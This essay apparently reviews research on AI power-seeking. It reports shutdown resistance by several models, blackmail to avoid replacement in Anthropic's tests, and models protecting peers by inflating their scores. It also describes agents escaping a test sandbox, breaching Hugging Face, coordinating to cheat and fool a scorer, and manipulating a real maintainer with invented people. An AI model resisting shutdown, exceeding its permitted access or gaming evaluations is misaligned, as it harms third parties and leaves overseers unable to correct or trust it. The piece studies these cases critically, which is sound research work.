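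To know whether a ranking reflects a goal, we have to check whether it affects what the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting. But the paper describes a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, much like the one in the earlier experiment, where models wrote no better essays for outcomes they had said they preferred. This weakens the alarming and the reassuring results in *Utility Engineering* equally, because if a model's stated preferences don't affect its actions, its stated dislike of coercive power won't restrain it either.

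### Errors that follow no goal

An AI system that pursued the wrong goal would tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how often this is true of language models. They split a model's error into bias, which is how far its average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next:

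> Error = bias² + variance

Suppose we repeatedly ask a system to set a room to 20 degrees. Here are three ways it could go wrong:

| Temperature it sets | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 24 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 22 or 26, equally often | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 16 or 24, equally often | 0 | 16 | 100% |

A system that always chooses 24 behaves as though it had the wrong target, while one that swings between 16 and 24 doesn't seem to be aiming at any particular wrong temperature. Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column error-incoherence.

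The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. For the science questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions take longer. But long attempts were also less coherent than short attempts at the same question, although they were about as accurate.

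Larger Qwen3 models became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal.

This is a good reason not to assume that a model has a hidden aim whenever it misbehaves, but it doesn't show how dangerous the remaining consistent errors are. Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If the system that alternates between 22 and 26 improved so that its squared bias fell from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 3, its error-incoherence would rise from 20% to 75%.

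How consistent behaviour looks also depends on which outcome we measure. A burglar who tries a different window every night may be after jewellery every time. The study used exam questions and programming tasks, which have a correct result, and measured how models miss it. It wasn't designed to detect a model that reliably pursues some other result by varied means. Hägele and colleagues also found that error-incoherence fell when they combined several attempts, so a group of agents that pool their work could be more coherent than any one of them.

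### Models that avoided being shut down

Shutdown tests the prediction more directly, because self-preservation is the first item on Bostrom's list. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials by the research group Palisade Research. The group gave thirteen models simple maths problems and a command that fetched the next problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that using the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

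Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the user made clear that shutdown mattered more than the current task, and to 2% only when the user gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction." Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

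The interpretability team at Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out why this happens, and published the results as Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They ran each version 1,000 times with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown would interrupt the task, with no earlier warning | 7% |
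| The user warns that this may happen and says to allow it | 84% |
| The user says that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and the model learns that a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Palisade's because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The 16% of failures in the second row therefore include runs in which the model only looked around before complying. In those runs, the model's written reasoning always mentioned the need to finish its task or save its work, and often the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs too.

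The team concluded that the models were confused about which instruction took priority and that the test provides little evidence of a survival drive. A commenter objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is what instrumental convergence predicts. A clear instruction can outweigh this reasoning in one test, but nobody can write an instruction for every undesirable action that might help with a task.

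One of the investigators replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model works out that being switched off would prevent it from doing its current task. In the general kind, training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The investigator thought that instruction-following and the narrow kind explain all the results. The commenter answered that the thesis only ever required the narrow kind, because the same reasoning applies to nearly every task.

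It helps to set out what each explanation predicts:

| Why the model avoids shutdown | After it has finished its task | When told clearly that shutdown comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Survival is a final goal | Still resists | Probably still resists, at least sometimes |
| Survival is an instrumental goal | Complies, unless it expects more work | Complies if it cares more about this instruction than about the task |
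| It misunderstands what the user wants | Complies | Complies |
| It is playing a role | Depends on the story | Depends on the story |

The last two rows of results are therefore good evidence that these models didn't strongly value survival for its own sake. They behaved as LeCun said the robot would once it had delivered the coffee. But the results can't show whether the models pursued survival as an instrumental goal or misunderstood what their users wanted. Both could be true, because a model that wrongly believes its user wants the answers above all else still has to reason that it can't provide them if it is off.

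If resistance to shutdown comes only from the present task, it should end with the task, but if long training on difficult tasks turns it into a general habit, it could appear even when nobody has set a task. A comment on Palisade's original post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, suggests that no sharp line separates task-specific resistance from the general habit, which would be an extended version of the reasoning about a particular task.

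Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks this gives little support to the claim that future systems would resist even when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. The maths test involved only one kind of task, with nothing serious at stake, and when the instructions were clear, the resistance came mostly from one of the thirteen models. A model that ignores a shutdown message to finish a maths problem might behave quite differently if it understood that continuing would kill people.

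### Blackmail and loyalty to other models

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025) tested models in situations where self-preservation would harm somebody. In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad also describes, Claude had access to a fictional company's emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

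Anthropic ran versions of this test on 16 models from several companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account, in which the company reports that models from every major developer showed some willingness to do such things. Anthropic attributed this behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, but knew of no case of it in ordinary use.

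In some versions of the experiment, the experimenters told the model that another model would replace it, and in others that the company's plans now conflicted with its assigned goal. Either message alone could produce harmful behaviour. The harmful behaviour after a goal conflict fits an instrumental explanation, because the model could protect its goal by stopping the executive. The harmful behaviour after a threat of replacement is harder to explain that way, although a model with a job to do may predict that its replacement will do it worse.

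Role-play is a serious alternative explanation. A secret affair, a deadline and a single useful piece of leverage are typical of a thriller, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers may just be continuing the story. Anthropic compared runs by what Claude Opus 4 wrote about its situation. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. So it wasn't misbehaving merely because it had identified the scenario as a test. This doesn't rule out role-play, since characters in a thriller also think their situation is real. Role-play wouldn't make such a model safe either, because if it could send real emails, a real person would receive the threat.

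Experiments at the University of California in 2026 found that models will also act to protect other models from shutdown, which none of Bostrom's five goals directly predicts. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, writes that this can include inflating another model's scores, and that models often do it without any explicit incentive. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers considered several explanations, including that models may have learned from human text to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

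Another model's survival usually doesn't help a model with its own task, so instrumental reasoning is a poor explanation for why a model would object to another being switched off. If the real cause is an aversion to harm, it might also explain some of what looks like instrumental self-preservation, because a model that objects to switching off any AI system will also object to being switched off itself.

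### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The developers or evaluators running the tests had instructed the agents to break into something and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Whether the attacks support the prediction depends on what the agents were trying to achieve.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the solutions to ExploitGym, the test they were taking. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said they went to extreme lengths for a rather narrow goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026),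 the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research then studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from a single week, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. One agent decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents, each working in a separate environment, used the board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, they most often said they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or passwords and computing infrastructure that the group could share.

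This is power-seeking in the sense that matters for Goal Pursuit. The agents acquired passwords, infrastructure and allies, which are useful for many purposes. Nobody had given them that goal, and they did it because it would help them pass a test. Hadshar's finding that there were no public examples is therefore out of date.

The agents don't seem to have valued their own survival, however. Some volunteered to end their own runs early because this would produce information for the others. That is hard to explain if survival was each agent's final goal, or even a strong instrumental one. It makes more sense if their goal was the group's success, and it fits Bostrom's caveat about software that can copy itself. They may also have been imitating how people behave in teams.

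The agents worked hard to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer, but the investigators only rarely found agents that seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of the activity came from the research model, which the report calls "highly-persistent". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the behaviour wasn't confined to one week. Training may have encouraged cheating if it raised the agents' scores.

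OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected, so they hadn't broken out of anything.

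The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. In two of them, it did so because it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real.

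Mythos 5 also gave a small, clear example of an instrumental goal. It thought it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, so it tried several ways to get money to pay for a number. Nobody had asked it to acquire money, just as nobody asked Omohundro's chess robot to acquire a processor. The attempts all failed, and it stopped looking for money once it found it could manage without a phone number. Money was useful to it only as far as the task required, which is what Sharadin would expect of an agent with a limited goal.

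Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That description seems fair for the runs in which Claude believed it was in a simulation, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which knew it had reached a real company and found a reason to continue.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a third set of cases in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on the same kind of challenge, but this time the testers had deliberately provided internet access. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get a real software project to accept malicious code.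 It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

According to AISI, the agents did all this to complete their task. In several runs, an error in the instructions led them to believe that no permitted solution existed, which probably pushed them toward forbidden ones. But some agents behaved this way even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI couldn't tell exactly when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

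### How far the agents' goals reached

In all three sets of incidents, the organisations traced the agents' behaviour to the tasks the agents had been given. Survival or power was therefore probably not a final goal in these cases, and the most natural explanation is that it was an instrumental one. The agents also met more of Carlsmith's prerequisites than earlier systems did, since they planned, kept to their plans for hours or days, and considered options that their developers had never intended. In AISI's most serious case, the agent tried to manipulate the project's maintainer, and so sought what Bales calls power-over.

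As far as anyone has reported, the agents had no goal that extended beyond the test. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires an agent that would gain from permanently disempowering humanity. An agent whose goal is a good score on ExploitGym would gain very little from that, and it would have no use for Hugging Face's passwords once it had the score. The incidents are therefore strong evidence for a modest form of Goal Pursuit but weak evidence for the catastrophic form.

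They do count against one reason for optimism, Ngo's suggestion that an AI system's goals might come with sensible limits, as the goal of putting a cup on a table does for people. A person who had to break into another company to pass an exam would usually conclude that passing wasn't worth it, or that the examiners couldn't have meant that. Hundreds of agents concluded the opposite. Having a narrow goal didn't limit their methods, so giving an agent a small task doesn't guarantee that it will seek only a little power. The unreleased Claude model that stopped shows that some models do have such limits, though one run can't show how reliable they are.

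It is hard to generalise about rates from tests that ask a model to hack something and remove the filters that prevent hacking. Such tests are useful for finding out what a model can do, but they are a poor guide to what it will do for an ordinary customer. AISI reported no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing. Six runs out of 141,006 is a very low rate, but most of those runs presumably never offered a comparable opportunity.

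### Reading too much into a chimp

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Nim learned to make many signs, but the head of the project later concluded from video recordings that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers. The paper argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. It warns that people who study scheming risk making the same mistakes.

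Much of the evidence above is open to these criticisms. A single transcript of a model threatening its supervisor is an anecdote. Phrases like "AI solidarity" attribute a human motive to behaviour that may have a more ordinary cause. In the shutdown tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time when given clear instructions, which shows how much a careful comparison can change the interpretation of a model's behaviour.

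The 2026 incidents answer part of the criticism. Summerfield and colleagues work at AISI, and a year after their paper the institute reported that its own agents had tried to deceive real people in a way that had until recently been "largely theoretical". The maintainer who received those messages didn't need a generous interpretation to recognize an attempt at manipulation. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had far more than anecdotes, because they could compare the stated reasons of hundreds of agents.

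Defenders of this research can add that a forecast about power-seeking doesn't depend on human-like motives. Critics of the ape experiments wanted to know whether the chimpanzee Nim understood language, and clever imitation didn't count as understanding. But an agent that imitates a determined hacker well enough will acquire passwords it shouldn't have, which is the kind of behavior the forecast is about.

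The complaint about missing theory is harder to answer. An agent that cheats on a test might want to pass that test, to get high scores in general, or to please whoever set it, or it might be continuing a familiar story about a hacker. All four explanations fit what the agents did in July 2026. Rajcic and Søgaard raised this problem of granularity about the mouse and its cheese. But the explanations lead to different predictions about an agent that has already passed. An agent that wanted only to pass should stop, while one that wants high scores in general has a reason to keep its access to the scoring system for next time.

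## What research would reduce the uncertainty?

Many writers have tried to predict power-seeking while assuming almost nothing about what AI systems want. Thorstad takes Gallow's results as a sign that this approach won't work, and suggests that defenders of the prediction assume more about how systems are designed, how they learn and what they learn from. He also wants them to say exactly which kind of power they mean and why seeking it would disempower people. Researchers have begun to collect evidence on some of these points.

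### Which goals does training produce?

The theorems treat an agent's goals as a random draw. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried instead to predict goals from a system's training history. They trained small networks to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most of the networks were then trained again with a different object. Brown and Young put 108 of these networks in mazes with two objects and recorded which object each network reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes that no network had seen in training.

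The training did not require consistent preferences between objects, but the networks largely had them. The researchers gave each object a single score and used the scores to predict which of two objects a network would choose more often. They were right about 90% of the time on pairs they hadn't used to calculate the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first round of training survived the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the network came to value that feature more and developed weaker preferences for the second object's new features. Training on the same two objects in the opposite order could therefore produce quite different preferences.

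If language models behave similarly, the order of their training could matter a great deal. A model that first learned to defer to people might keep doing so through later training on difficult tasks, which would support the critics, but one that first learned to finish tasks regardless of the consequences might keep that habit through later safety training. However, these were tiny networks in what Brown and Young call a toy setting, and nothing in the mazes resembled power.

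Researchers could add something to the mazes that helps in reaching any object, such as a tool that opens walls. If the networks ignored the tool in new mazes where it would help, that would count against Goal Pursuit. If they collected it only when a wall was in the way, they would be treating it as a means. If they collected it even when it was useless, that would suggest training had made it a final goal. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* includes this last possibility for power, because a system that keeps finding power useful in training could come to want it for its own sake.

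For large models there is more theory than experiment. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) starts from the idea that training strengthens whatever motives lead to rewarded behaviour. Several very different motives could earn equally high rewards. The table compares them with the motives developers intend, which may earn slightly less if the rewards are flawed.

| What drives the system | If developers openly offer a high reward for bad work | If it finds a real chance to gain lasting power |
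|---|---|---|
| Getting reward | Does the bad work | Probably acts much as it did in training |
| A long-term goal that it hides | Refuses, so that developers will still deploy it | Takes the chance |
| A patchwork of narrower motives | Depends on the motives | Depends on the motives |
| What its developers intended | Refuses | Leaves it alone |

Developers could use the offer in the middle column as a test. A system that accepts probably wants reward, but one that refuses might be either well-behaved or scheming. The test is therefore least informative about scheming, which is the most dangerous case.

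The post also says its approach won't help much if a system's motives depend heavily on the order in which it learned things. Brown and Young found this dependence in their mazes. The approach also leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, calls this the most important gap.

### Looking for goals inside a model

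Carlsmith's electricity-grid system never considers a plan that involves gaining influence. Another system might consider such a plan and reject it as too risky. Both would behave well in a test, but the second might act differently if the plan became less risky. Examining their internal workings could reveal the difference before that happened.

Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of a grid from a model's internal activity as the model crossed it, and found that the results depended on when they examined that activity. Their probe's accuracy fell from about 75% of squares before the model reasoned about its move to about 60% afterwards, while their accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. They suggest that the model shifts from representing its surroundings to choosing a step. Researchers who examined only the moment of action might therefore find the step and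 miss the goal behind it.

A powerful enough probe could also compute a route itself, giving the false impression that the model had planned one. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues compared probes of three sizes. The largest did not consistently do best, which suggests that the plans came from the model. But the researchers showed the model the whole grid, because language models, including leading ones, navigated badly when shown only part of it.

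The researchers couldn't reliably redirect the model by editing the activity that their probes read. Succeeding at this would be the most informative result here. Suppose researchers changed what looked like a represented goal, and the model then made competent plans for the new goal, including new ways to get resources. This would be strong evidence of what Carlsmith calls clean goal-directedness, and Bostrom's reasoning would apply fairly directly. If the edit only disrupted a few habits, it would make more sense to predict the model's behaviour from those habits. Failing to find a goal would be only weak evidence that the model has none, because the researchers might have used the wrong probe.

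One practical reason to continue this research is that training may improve a model's results on safety tests without changing its underlying motives, as *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* points out.

### Does behaviour follow incentives?

Tarsney would most like to know how likely an agent with unknown goals is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it worse off. This is hard to answer from theory because the result depends heavily on how agents value failure. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 1 to every agent, the value of complying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and an attempt to gain power has a 10% chance of success. If failure is always worth 0, 10% of agents will make the attempt. If the value of failure is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the value of complying, 55%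 will. Experiments are a better guide than theory to how real systems value being caught and switched off.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits or disabling the controls that would shut a machine down. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. The researchers also changed the tasks in various ways to see what affected the rate:

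| Change to the task | Effect on the shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| The official procedure stops working | Up 15.7 percentage points, from 1.9% to 17.6% |
| The rules permit the shortcut | Up 6.2 points |
| The rules are vague | Up 4.8 points |
| The task is critical | No change |
| A permitted shortcut no longer helps | Down 7.6 points |

Models took the shortcut more often when they needed it and less often when it was useless, as we would expect if they take it because it helps. But even when nothing else would work, they didn't take it more than 80% of the time. In one task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team to prevent a slowdown. GPT-5.5 got stuck at the same point, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

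The result for critical tasks offers limited reassurance because the official procedure still worked in those runs, so higher stakes gave the models little reason to break the rules. A better test would raise the stakes and block the procedure in the same run.

In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the procedure was blocked, and in 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the policy. Giving the models an approved way to report the problem worked equally well. If such simple measures keep working as models improve, that would support Thorstad's point that a threat should worry us less if it is easy to remove.

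*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found less evidence that models respond to consequences. The study collected over 600,000 responses from 23 models in 11 scenarios and varied 12 features independently. One feature was whether misbehaviour would achieve anything. In one scenario, an assistant could misbehave by not sending an email that argued against a purchase. In some versions, the user's calendar showed a meeting with the recipient later that day, so the recipient would hear the message anyway. Changes of this kind had little effect on how often models misbehaved.

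The researchers take this as some evidence that models aren't strongly driven by consequences. They also point out that the clues were often subtle, so the models may have missed them. In the shortcut experiment, by contrast, most models that took the shortcut had first tried the official procedure and seen it failing, which may be why usefulness mattered more there.

Neither experiment varied how long the agent could use what it gained, or its chance of gaining it. Researchers could give an agent a job that lasts an hour, a week or a year, and an unauthorised way to get more computing power with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success. An agent that reasons as Omohundro and Bostrom expect should try this more often as the job gets longer and the odds improve. An agent that is playing a role should respond more to the story than to the job's length or the odds. If an agent never tried in any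 version, that would suggest a strong inhibition, unless it had realised it was being tested.

Studies that find low rates of power-seeking also need to check that their method can detect it. *SysAdmin* (2026) reports power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks, and a lower rate after correcting for the AI judge's errors. In a separate test, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, to confirm that their method would detect it.

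Some uncertainty will remain after all of these experiments. Carlsmith and Tarsney expect an AI to be most tempted to seek power when it is nearly certain to succeed. Researchers cannot safely give a model a real chance like that, so they can only simulate one, and a capable model may recognise the simulation.

### Do goals become more consistent as models improve?

The prediction is about advanced systems, so trends matter as much as current behaviour. The evidence on trends so far is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models state more consistent preferences, but Hägele and colleagues found that models make less consistent errors when they reason for longer.

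To look for a trend with capability, Järviniemi and colleagues sorted their models into four groups, mostly by the length of task each could complete, from models like GPT-4o up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of the twelve features they varied, six should matter to a strategic agent, including a threat to replace it. The other six included the date and instructions to consult humans. The two sets explained misbehaviour about equally well, and the strategic features did not become clearly more or less important as capability rose.

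More capable models reacted more strongly when their assigned goal conflicted with what the humans wanted. They may have held their goals more firmly, but part of the effect has a more innocent explanation. In the scenario where the effect was largest, the newest Claude models often asked the user to clarify before they would send the email.

These trends are also tentative because the researchers typically saw no misbehaviour at first and had to adjust the scenarios until some appeared. If they had adjusted a scenario that included a threat until a model misbehaved, removing the threat would probably have reduced the misbehaviour whatever had caused it, because everything else was tuned to the version with the threat. They reduced this problem by trying their adjustments on randomly chosen versions and models, but the scenarios are still unlike ordinary use.

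Different models also have different training, so it is hard to isolate the effect of capability by comparing them. Researchers would learn more by following one model through its training and repeatedly giving it versions of the same job that take an hour, a day or a week. Omohundro's view would gain support if the model increasingly pursued the same unintended result by different routes and kept resources from one step to the next. If longer jobs mainly produced more scattered errors, or if the model became more consistent only at doing what its users wanted, Grace's idea of weak pseudo-agents would look like a better guide.

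### When is one agent's gain another's loss?

Tarsney's 2025 model contains a single agent, so it doesn't show when seeking power would take power from others. Tarsney asks for formal work on when disempowering others is itself a convergent instrumental goal.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what such work might look for. An AI system and a town each use 50 units of electricity. The system can build power stations that supply up to 40 more units, at a cost of 2 per unit, or it can take electricity from the town. Suppose the town's defences make taking a unit cost 3. A system that wants 80 units will build, and the town will lose nothing. A system that wants 120 can reach only 90 by building, and will take the other 30 from the town if they are worth more than 3 each. If weaker defences reduce the cost of taking a unit to 1, even the system that wants 80 will take the extra 30 from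 the town rather than build.

Control of an off switch works differently, because nobody can build more of it, so the system can gain control only if the town loses the same amount. If the town can always switch the system off, the system can't guarantee that it will stay on. A good model would therefore treat resources and control separately, which would also help to answer Thorstad's question about which kind of power the argument needs.

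If models like this led to disempowerment even when agents could build, trade or make deals, defenders would have a much better argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. If disempowerment happened only with insatiable agents or helpless people, defenders would have to show that those conditions are likely.

### How much could an answer matter?

Most of this research bears on Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways. We can change his 40% estimate for that premise and multiply the six probabilities again. In the last column, we treat the first two premises as certain, since companies now have good reasons to build AI agents and are doing so.

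| Probability of premise 3 | Product with Carlsmith's other figures | Product if premises 1 and 2 are certain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 100% | 12.8% | 24.7% |

Raising the probability of the third premise from 10% to 80% makes the product of the premises' probabilities eight times as large. With Carlsmith's other figures, evidence about this premise alone could bring the product close to zero but couldn't raise it above 12.8%, because a catastrophe also requires that people deploy power-seeking systems and fail to stop them.

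The same research would probably change other premises too. Evidence that systems seek only as much power as their task requires should also lower the probability of the fifth premise, that power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly everyone. If the probabilities of the third and fifth premises both fell to 10%, the product would be about 0.3%. If they rose to 80% and 70%, it would be about 18%.

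### Acting before the answers arrive

Tarsney thinks an even chance of power-seeking would be reason enough to worry. Thorstad thinks that concern on the present scale needs "a correspondingly strong argument". His examples include an international summit that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, and more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk. He also points out that the money and attention could go to poverty, global health or climate change instead.

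The disagreement is mostly about expensive measures. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a policy would halve its probability. If that probability is 1.3%, the policy is worth about 6 units, and if it is 10.3%, about 51. A policy that costs 5 units is worthwhile at either probability, while one that costs 30 is worthwhile only at the higher one. Someone who thinks losing humanity's whole future would be vastly worse than 1,000 units will support the 30-unit policy at either probability.

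Defenders can say that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Critics can answer that the same defense is available for countless imagined dangers, and that nobody can afford costly precautions against them all. Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face now provide more evidence for the danger from AI than exists for most of those others, though cheating on a test is far less extreme than trying to disempower humanity.

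Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the most informative evidence may come from systems that are already hard to control. Governments and companies could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which results would justify expensive measures. For example, one might be that agents make more unauthorised attempts to gain resources as their odds of success improve and their tasks get longer. Letting outside researchers test models for this pattern before release would cost little compared with a long halt in development, and the results could change minds on either side.
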